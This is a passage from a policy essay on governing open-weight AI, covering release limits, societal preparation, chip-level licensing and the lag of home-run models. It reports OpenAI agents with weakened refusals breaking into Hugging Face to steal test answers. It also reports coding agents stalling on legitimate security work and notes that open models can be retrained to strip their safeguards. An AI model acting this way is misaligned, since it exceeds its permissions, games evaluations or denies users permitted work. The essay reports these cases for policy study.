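Such a limit would miss smaller versions of a model if it covered only a developer's largest one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash while the full model's weights were still to come. Flash needs about 160 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which is too much for most home computers but less than half of what the full model needs.

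If a model small enough for a laptop became dangerous, the argument for restricting release would apply to it directly, and a threshold based on size would be useless. Amodei's proposal avoids this problem by testing for capability. A commenter under Greenblatt's post suggests treating small and large models separately for now. The commenter expects small models to become able to help bioterrorists somewhat later than large ones, and says that withholding only the largest would hinder safety research little because researchers mostly use small ones. The commenter also says developers lose less by leaving virology out of a small model's training data, because customers who need it would use a bigger model. This approach seems sensible for as long as small models lag behind. But far more people can afford to retrain a small model than to train a frontier one, so a limit on release will be hardest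 to enforce for the models that run at home.

### When other developers do not hold back

Anthropic never expected its restraint to stop other companies. In June it predicted that many of them would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. By August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though it was still well behind at turning them into attacks. In a June article in Lawfare, Tom Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and told governments to prepare for a Mythos-level model on every desk.

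Delaying the release of a model by a few months is worthwhile for software, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws. The case for restriction is strongest for biology, but a delay by one company helps much less there. If a defence takes years, as Amodei says, a few months make little difference, and only a limit that nearly every capable developer observes would help.

A wider limit would have to bind only the few organisations able to train a frontier model, not everyone with a computer. But all of them would have to comply, because once one such model is public, withholding another of equal ability achieves almost nothing. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks this may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological attacks. Z.ai's two-week delay is slight evidence that he is right. But such a short delay does a company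 little harm, and nobody has yet seen a Chinese developer give up a major release for safety reasons.

### Rules that suit the companies already in front

Mandatory tests take time and money, which Anthropic can spare more easily than a startup can. Amodei welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models. Exempting them would remove most of the burden, but a startup would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

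Restricted access creates a different problem, because the company decides who gets the best tools for defence. Z.ai made this complaint about Mythos, arguing that small security teams and developers of free software should have such tools too. Hugging Face's experience supports the complaint. When OpenAI's agents broke in, the guardrails on American frontier models hindered the investigation, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Anthropic has since widened access, letting security professionals apply for one of three tiers from October, but it still decides which applications to approve.

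The programmer who writes as antirez thinks the whole debate is misdirected, because the first serious accident will probably happen inside a frontier lab while it tests a new model, much as OpenAI's did. That is a good reason to test closed models as strictly as open ones, as Amodei's proposal would do, but published weights would still be just as hard to recall.

The best way to handle the conflict of interest is to take the decision away from the companies. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might be the right one to run large security projects like Glasswing. If such a body also ran the tests and decided who qualified for early access, a startup or a Chinese lab would have less reason to suspect that limits on release were meant to protect Anthropic's sales.

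## The case for preparing society instead of stopping the spread

A third group expects dangerous capabilities to reach private machines whatever governments and developers do, so it wants most of the effort to go into defence. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made this case in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts most of the reasoning behind restricted release, including that AI may soon make it much easier to attack power grids or build biological weapons, that some people will try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to keep models capable of this from most people indefinitely.

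### Why the spread is hard to stop

The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a rule about frontier models applies to only a few rich companies. But the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

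Each kind of misuse requires a fixed level of AI ability. A model that can help a novice make smallpox is just as dangerous after better models appear, and each year more people can afford to build one like it. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Rules against a fixed level of AI ability would likewise have to cover smaller and smaller developers.

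Even if every large company stopped publishing weights, volunteers could pool their computers to train a model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe startups that trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. Those models did worse than others of their size, and Kryś and colleagues expect the big companies to stay ahead.

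These are strong arguments against a permanent ban but much weaker ones against a delay. Toner says that AI which once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. That much time would be very useful to defenders, and Toner supports limited efforts to postpone open release.

### Using the preparation window

Toner calls the preparation window an "adaptation buffer". By her definition, it begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Developers can therefore lengthen the window by delaying open release, and testers can do so by giving earlier warning. In 2025, Toner judged that the window had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

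Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible preparations by where they interrupt an attack. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up secret files:

- To avoid the attack, the company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, and the state can threaten punishment.
- To defend against it, the company can train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files.
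- To remedy the harm, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot trust them.

Remedies for an attack on infrastructure include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. These measures work the same way whether the attacker's model runs in a data centre or on a laptop, so they are attractive when nobody can supervise the model.

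### One flaw, from discovery to old devices

A flaw in wolfSSL, free software that billions of devices use for secure connections, shows how tight the timetable can be. Anthropic reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so an attacker could run a fake bank site that looked real.

AISI compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar hacking scores and estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so by that estimate, downloadable models with the same hacking skill would arrive between early August and early November.

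A person has to confirm that a flaw like this is real before anyone can fix it. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers, who then write a patch. The wolfSSL patch was ready by 22 May, which left 11 to 24 weeks to get it onto devices.

The hardest part is getting the patch onto devices. wolfSSL is a component of other products, so each manufacturer has to put the new version into its own software, test it and send out an update. A modern phone may then install the update overnight, but the owner of an old router may have to install it by hand, and if the manufacturer has gone out of business there may be no update. A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic's count of fixes covers patches that maintainers have written,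 so it does not measure how many devices are safe.

Around the end of August, about 14 weeks after the wolfSSL patch, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which rivals Mythos at finding flaws. AISI's estimate held up well for finding flaws, though AISI had warned that it might not predict when open models would catch up with Mythos. GLM-5.3 needs a server, so a hacker with only a gaming computer must wait longer for a model this good. Defenders can't rely on that extra time, because other hackers can rent a server.

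wolfSSL was also lucky to get attention early. About five months into Anthropic's project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated that only about a tenth of its findings had reached Anthropic's public ledger. For flaws found in the first weeks, most of the window had gone before the maintainers heard about them. Some of these flaws matter less than Claude's ratings suggest. Where both Claude and the maintainers had rated a flaw, Claude called 91.5% of them serious and the maintainers 51.3%. But somebody still has to check them all.

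Anthropic says that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Four to seven months therefore looks long enough for a well-run company to patch its own software, but too short for many old devices. Owners of those devices need protection that doesn't depend on a patch, such as stricter default settings, two-factor authentication, or a replacement device.

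The window may also be shorter than these dates imply. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers could already find many of the same flaws with other models in April. But Mythos did have a clear lead in carrying out whole attacks, since it was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

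### Getting better tools to defenders

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks that keeping the best models from attackers has become the wrong priority. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written soon after GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, Saxe explains that hackers who used a closed model had to leave a record of their methods and targets with its provider. With GLM-5.2 they can avoid this by running the model privately on eight data-centre chips, and they can also retrain it to accept any request. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords.

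Saxe therefore wants security teams and the companies that make their tools to have the strongest closed models, even if some attackers get access too. He argues that providers can at least monitor how people use a closed model, and that defenders have been fixing newly found flaws far faster than attackers have exploited them. He gives no figures for this comparison or for how many criminals had switched to open models. One reader was surprised that criminals had not made more use of DeepSeek's capable V4 models, and suggested this was because large models are still hard to set up and outside hosting companies monitor their customers. If so, needing a server to run these models still gives some protection.

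In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe fuzzers as a precedent for giving everyone powerful tools. These programs feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because an AI agent may also write the attack and carry it out, whereas a fuzzer just finds the flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites.

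### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July showed that defenders may need downloadable models too. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with public models.

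Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. To work out what the agents had done, the security team first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to frontier models through their providers' commercial services. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies these frontier models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

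Hugging Face learned only afterwards that the agents were OpenAI's. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had weakened the models' refusals so that it could measure their hacking ability, and that the models had broken in to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI then accepted Hugging Face into its trusted access programme for defenders.

If Hugging Face had already belonged to such a programme, a closed model might have been enough. But the company would still have had to send sensitive data outside its own systems, possibly to the firm whose models had attacked it. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

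Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, soon reported a similar problem in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). He says his team asked coding agents running Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, its own free software. One stopped early and the other tried to switch to a weaker model, so the team used GLM-5.2 and another large Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3. Ng was promoting OpenWorker, and he does not say what flaws the open models found. His account is good evidence that filters obstruct legitimate work, but weaker evidence that open models do that work well.

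In an earlier letter, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng concludes from the Hugging Face case that open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety. The claim that they make defence easier is well supported. Whether they increase safety also depends on how much they help attackers, which the attack on Hugging Face does not show because it came from closed models.

Neither case involved an ordinary home computer. A reader of Hugging Face's post asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters, which could run on a gaming graphics card, would be good enough for a small organisation investigating an attack. Another replied that the larger GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers. A small business could afford that, but a school with one ordinary desktop would still need the smaller model, which nobody in the discussion had tested on such an attack.

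### Harms that nobody can patch

Defence is much slower in biology. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Only stockpiling and monitoring could make much progress within months. Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on stopping an attacker earlier, since anyone making a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and governments can track dangerous materials.

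Screening is one of the best ideas in this approach because it does not require control of anyone's laptop. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and one success could start a pandemic. For biology, preparation is therefore worth doing alongside a delay in releasing dangerous models, but it is a poor replacement for that delay. Toner's position allows for this, so her disagreement with people like Amodei is largely about how long a delay can last.

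Fake sexual images of real people are a harder case. Bernardi and colleagues listed them in 2024, along with AI-generated images of child abuse, among the harms that open-weight models had already caused. Some image generators run on an ordinary gaming computer, so the time to prepare before this capability spread has passed. People can't protect their photographs the way they can patch software, and the person making the images works in private. That leaves little except punishing offenders and helping victims get the images taken down, often after others have copied them. Restricting new releases would not help much, because it cannot remove generators that people already have.

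### Who pays for the preparation

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks, but they do not measure this neglect. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want resilience to become central. The essay also announces their new organisation for researching resilience.

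Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the costs of preparation fall on a few organisations while the benefits are spread widely. For example, a hospital that replaces its old equipment pays the whole bill, but it also protects other organisations that hackers might have attacked through its network. Each organisation therefore tends to spend too little on preparation.

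Governments could make up the difference, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the United States is bad at this kind of work. It requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. They still prefer preparation, because a policy of restriction alone could collapse after one breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train. That risk is a good reason to start preparing now, but it doesn't justify giving up restrictions before schools, hospitals and power companies have the defences meant to replace them.

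## The case for building controls into chips

A fourth group thinks it is possible to supervise a model on someone's own machine, contrary to the assumption behind both restricting release and preparing for the spread. Anyone can copy a model's weights, but very few companies can make a good chip. Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the most advanced AI chips come essentially from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC. Only a handful of companies design the processors in phones and laptops too. If all of them built in the same controls, governments would have some control over every new machine, and developers could keep publishing weights.

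### Why restriction might backfire

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that people who lose access to a good model will look for a source that is harder to monitor. They may use tools their employer forbids, turn to providers in countries with weaker rules, or buy smuggled chips. Poorer countries lose most, because they cannot train their own models. According to a count Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only way for a ministry or hospital to use AI without depending on a foreign company.

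The point about poorer countries is strong, but the evidence that restriction leads people to get around it in secret is weaker. In one survey, 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools, but that is little evidence of what happens when a developer withholds weights. The other main example is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before US authorities broke it up in 2025. The smugglers were evading a control on hardware, the kind of control Gomes wants governments to rely on.

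### How a chip could enforce a licence

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI. Designs differ, but a licence that works offline would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secure module into the chip. The module holds a secret key unique to that chip and the public key of whoever issues licences.
2. When the computer starts, the module checks that the chip's basic software carries the right signature. It can then sign a statement of which chip it is and what software it is running, which is attestation.
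3. To request a licence, the module generates a random number. The owner sends this to the licensing authority over the internet, or on a memory stick if the machine is offline.
4. The authority signs a licence that contains the random number, a budget of computation and perhaps an expiry date.
5. The module checks the signature against the stored public key, which needs no connection. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence or borrowing one from another chip.
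6. The module subtracts from the budget as the chip works. When the budget or the time runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner renews the licence.

An expiry date is hard to enforce on an offline computer because the owner can set the clock back. The module therefore needs its own protected clock, or the licence has to expire after a set number of operations instead of days.

Some of these controls already exist. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused in at the factory, checks the signature on its software and can produce attestations. Adding more would take little extra circuitry. One design uses 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, which is at most half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. But Ansari found no working prototype of a chip that counts its own operations and enforces a limit, and rates both the counter and the off-switch as still needing research.

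In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its computing performance. That would end a large training run, but it might do little to stop someone chatting with a model at home. A 32-billion-parameter model needs about 64 billion operations per token, so a gaming card that normally does 100 trillion operations per second could still generate about 15 tokens per second at 1% of its performance. The slowdown is limited because memory speed, not computing performance, is normally the main constraint when a card serves one person. Long prompts would take far longer to process. But unless the chip also slowed its memory, the chatbot could remain usable after games had become unplayable.

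### Three rules to start with

Gomes proposes three minimal rules for chips that have such modules:

- Every training run above a set amount of computation must leave a signed record of how much it used and on which chips.
- A model trained with roughly as much computation as today's frontier models may run only as registered copies, each tied to attested hardware.
- Each chip must check in at regular intervals. If it misses a check-in it loses some capabilities, but it does not shut down.

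The first rule would miss the retraining that people do at home because it records only large training runs. Gomes criticises the EU's AI Act for the same gap, since removing a model's safeguards takes negligible computation, far below the Act's threshold.

The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights. If the weights are stored on an ordinary disk, any machine without a module can load another copy. To prevent that, developers would have to encrypt the weights and unlock them only for approved chips, and the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. The technology is also immature. One prototype that Gomes cites can move a protected program between machines in 0.7 seconds, but its developers measured this with at most 16 kilobytes of data. Even at 4 bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up a million times as much space.

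The second rule would not apply to most home models anyway. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Meta used less than a tenth of that to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Only the third rule, on checking in, would make much difference to an ordinary laptop, and only if the laptop had a module.

### The computers people already own

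Suppose that from some date every new home computer has a licensing module, and each year owners replace 20% of the remaining computers without one. After *n* years, the share without a module is 0.8ⁿ, which is 80% after one year, 33% after five and 11% after ten. If owners replace only 10% a year, 59% remain after five years and 35% after ten.

Chip makers would first have to develop the module, which would take 18 months to four years by an estimate Ansari cites. If they started now, and owners replaced 20% of home computers a year, a third would still lack a module sometime between 2033 and 2035. Even this is optimistic, because old computers often stay in use after being sold or given away, and the people who most want to avoid controls would keep theirs.

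Gomes replies that rules for new products can succeed while old ones stay in use, as they did when governments phased out leaded petrol and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The comparison is fair for data centres, because companies at the frontier have to keep buying new chips, but it doesn't suit home computers. An old refrigerator gets no more harmful with age, but an old gaming computer can run more capable AI each year as developers fit more ability into models of the same size. A criminal who needs a fixed level of help from AI may be able to get it in 2033 from a graphics card bought today.

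Owners also have unlimited time to tamper with their machines in private. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, the sealed area that Intel built into its processors. Ansari concludes that governments should aim for chips that reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than chips that nobody can break. But this works only if somebody inspects the chips, which is possible in data centres but not in every home.

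### Telling a dangerous answer from a game

A module built into a chip can count operations, tokens or running time, but it cannot measure harm. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which sets out a licensing scheme for AI agents, therefore relies on people and systems outside the chip to judge harm.

Counting operations can detect large training runs because hardly anything else uses so much computation, but it can't detect a single dangerous answer. If a 32-billion-parameter model writes 2,000 tokens of instructions for a crime, it performs about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, which would take the gaming card assumed above a little over a second at full speed. An hour of gaming at full speed uses as much computation as about 2,800 such answers, so any limit that allows an evening of gaming also allows thousands of harmful answers.

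A chip might instead recognise the type of work it is doing. Software has identified AI training in data centres with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. It also recognises only the type of work, and a model does the same sort of arithmetic whether it is explaining how to make poison or bread. Games and photo editors now run neural networks too, to sharpen images.

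A list of approved models would work much better than a list of banned ones, which would be easy to evade because changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint. Games consoles already run only software that their maker has signed, and a laptop could in principle block unsigned models in the same way. But the chip would first have to detect that a program is an AI model, and anyone who retrained a model for their own language or trade would need permission to run it. An approved list is the most effective version of chip control for home computers, and it would bring local AI close to vendor-managed AI.

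### Who signs the licences, and what they learn

*Resourced Authority* points out that a licensing scheme gives power to whoever holds the signing key. A government with that key could slow down the computers of a rival or a newspaper. To guard against this, Gomes wants several independent parties to sign before anyone can throttle a chip, as with the locks on nuclear weapons. The plan also includes public logs of every action, rules that lapse unless renewed, and seats for civil society groups.

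*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip could require several signatures too. But Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one signatory doesn't respond. A stolen signing key would be another problem, because some designs put the matching public key in permanent memory. The thief could license chips already sold, and the authority could not replace the public key on them.

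Check-ins from home computers would also reveal much more about individuals than check-ins from servers. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each use of a model affects privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs. An offline licence needs less information, and the authority might learn only which chip the request came from and how much computation it has used. Even so, police could use a list of people whose computers do a great deal of AI work to look for dissidents, and a regime could cripple a dissident's laptop by refusing to renew its licence. Longer licences mean fewer reports but give a criminal more time before anyone can intervene.

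### Pooled home machines

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of training a model across many places. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips in several data centres. In decentralised training, volunteers contribute their own machines, possibly including gaming computers, and nobody is in charge. Both have become easier because each machine can now train its own copy of the model on part of the data and combine its results with the others only occasionally. The newer methods often cut the traffic between machines by a factor of 500. In one run over the ordinary internet, the machines synchronised once every 38 minutes.

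Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. If that many cards shared the 7.2 × 10²³ operations that trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each would do about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The gaming card assumed above could do that in seven hours at full speed. A real run would take much longer, because AI training is a different kind of work from Folding@home's and home cards would reach only part of their full speed. Even so, the meter on each card would show nothing to distinguish it from a keen gamer's card.

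The authority could notice such a run only by collecting reports from all the machines and working out which belonged together, which would mean more surveillance of private computers. Cutting off some machines might not stop the run, because the network can reorganise and continue without them. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training system. Pooling home machines seems a poor way to train a frontier model, but it could plausibly get around a limit on each chip.

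### What the proposals and the law cover

Most of these proposals are for data-centre hardware. Gomes wants modules in new AI accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is about the same kind of chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes offline licences as a "pause button" for large training runs.

The US Chip Security Act has an even narrower purpose. It aims to support export controls by catching people who smuggle AI chips to China. It was not yet law by 9 December 2026, but The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days.

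*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism need not be in the chip, since on-site audits can count. Another option is for the chip to answer signals from trusted servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

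The June text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, to cover chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. It would therefore impose no requirements on someone with a gaming computer.

Even this modest scheme has met resistance. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026) complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the deadline for the first mechanisms has slipped from 180 days to a year, and that stronger ones might not be compulsory until about four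 years after the Act passes.

Controls on data-centre chips could still be useful for open-weight models as large as GLM-5.3, which most people can run only on a server. They would not cover a workstation that keeps such a model in ordinary memory, or a smaller model distilled from it and running on a laptop.

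## How far home computers trail the best AI

The longer a frontier capability takes to reach home computers, the more a delay in releasing models can achieve. A prominent 2026 estimate puts the lag at four months, but it covers open-weight models of any size, and the best of those need a server. The evidence suggests a lag of roughly 8 to 12 months on public tests for a computer with a good gaming graphics card. The lag is probably longer for tasks that a model works on for hours unsupervised, though the measurements for those are poor.

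### One gaming card against the frontier

Epoch AI made the most direct measurement in August 2025. It first calculated the largest model that fits on the best gaming card of each period at 4 bits per weight: 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the later RTX 5090. It then plotted the scores of the best models under those limits against their release dates, did the same for frontier models, and measured the average distance between the two trends. The lag depended on the test:

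- 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks
- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects
- 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, the hard science questions
- 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

The index included MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so the three shorter lags are not independent. LM Arena, the only test based on people's preferences, showed by far the longest lag. This is consistent with Epoch's warning that developers tune small models to benchmarks, though LM Arena has its own limitations. Home models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

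Epoch's method slightly overstates how well home computers do. Epoch checked that each model would fit at 4 bits, but it took the scores from published tests, which usually run the uncompressed model. It also assumed a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which more than doubles the size of the KV cache. By Epoch's memory figures, that would cut the RTX 5090's limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, below the 32 billion of several of the best models in the study.

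### Open-weight models that need a server

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by an average of four months. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted an open model as level if that model scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to have a higher score outright.

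AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks they had to break into. Taking over one of the networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on that network. AISI could not tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

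The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results, on hacking and on reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
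| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag for home computers is probably at least as large as these figures, because a model small enough to run on a gaming card is rarely better than the best model of any size. None of the figures measures that lag directly.

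It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI's latest figure for hacking is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch's figure of four months is up from an average of three between January 2023 and October 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, argues that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the article treats as the start of the era of agents. But this trend rests on only three eras, and the leaders had moved further ahead by the time open models caught up. If the article had started the latest era with GPT-5.2, the catch-up would have taken six months. About half a year seems a reasonable summary of the lag for the largest open models.

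Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and closed developers don't always release their best models, so the best AI may be ahead of the models Epoch can measure.

### Gaming cards, laptops and phones in 2026

Epoch's list of open-weight research includes no repeat of the gaming-card study, but its May 2026 data allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, scored 144.9. It is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model small enough to run on an RTX 5090. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be equally good, but a ten-month lag is hardly shorter than the 2025 estimate.

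Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports a slightly shorter lag. By April, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting on Artificial Analysis' index. The Qwen model can run on a MacBook once quantised. It scored 42 on the index, while the best closed models had by then reached 57.

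Expensive laptops can hold larger models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares the best open-weight models that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. In May 2024 that was Llama 3 70B, which scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index. Two years later it was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 47, though the laptop's maximum memory had not changed. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 does not mean a model is twice as intelligent as one that scores 10. The score of 47 is also probably for the full model, while the laptop runs a version with many of its weights reduced to about 2 bits.

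Phones are much further behind. In September, MiniCPM5-2B, the best open-weight model with fewer than 4 billion parameters, scored 15 on the Artificial Analysis index (2026). On an earlier version of the index, Google's Gemma 3 from March 2025 scored 10 and the first release of Alibaba's much larger Qwen3 235B scored 20. So a phone in late 2026 can run a model roughly as capable as a good open-weight model from early 2025, which was well short of the frontier even then.

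The remaining difference may not matter much for everyday questions. Tunguz, in *Intelligence per watt*, summarises research by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, who compared answers from local and frontier models. The best local model won or tied 23.2% of the time in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. Counting ties this way favours the local model on easy questions, but many questions people ask are easy. The result is weak evidence about agents, which must complete many steps in a row.

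### What a household can buy

Epoch priced the RTX 5090 graphics card alone at under $2,500 in August 2025. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports StorageReview's late-November tests of small desktop machines running Alibaba's newest 27B model. A $4,000 Corsair machine was the fastest for one user, at 19.8 tokens per second. With eight requests at once, an ASUS machine was the fastest, at 40 tokens per second in total, or five per request. That speed would be tolerable for a family or small office using chat, but too slow for eight busy agents.

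Long tasks are slow at these speeds. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the same model ran through a commercial service at 64 tokens per second and took an average of 28.8 minutes per task, enough time to write about 110,000 tokens. The Corsair machine would take at least 93 minutes to write as much, and longer in practice because an agent also reads a great deal. Each task cost Artificial Analysis $3.53, so the price of the computer would buy about 1,130 tasks from the service. The Corsair would have to run nonstop for ten weeks to complete that many.

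StorageReview found that Dell's 64 GB and 128 GB machines performed equally until the smaller one ran out of memory. Holding a server-sized model entirely on graphics cards costs far more. At 4 bits, GLM-5.2 would fill twelve RTX 5090s, which cost about $30,000 at Epoch's price, not counting the very unusual computer needed to hold them. A workstation with a lot of ordinary memory is cheaper. Axel Labs ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on one, and that model was among the best that anyone could download in October. So a rich enthusiast who is willing to wait for answers may be only about half a year behind the frontier, while a family with one gaming card is further behind.

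### Why small models look better on tests than in use

In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. Willison (2026) called it "a truly astonishing model" because it scored one point below GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model with 1.7 trillion parameters. Claude Opus 5, the leader at the time, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

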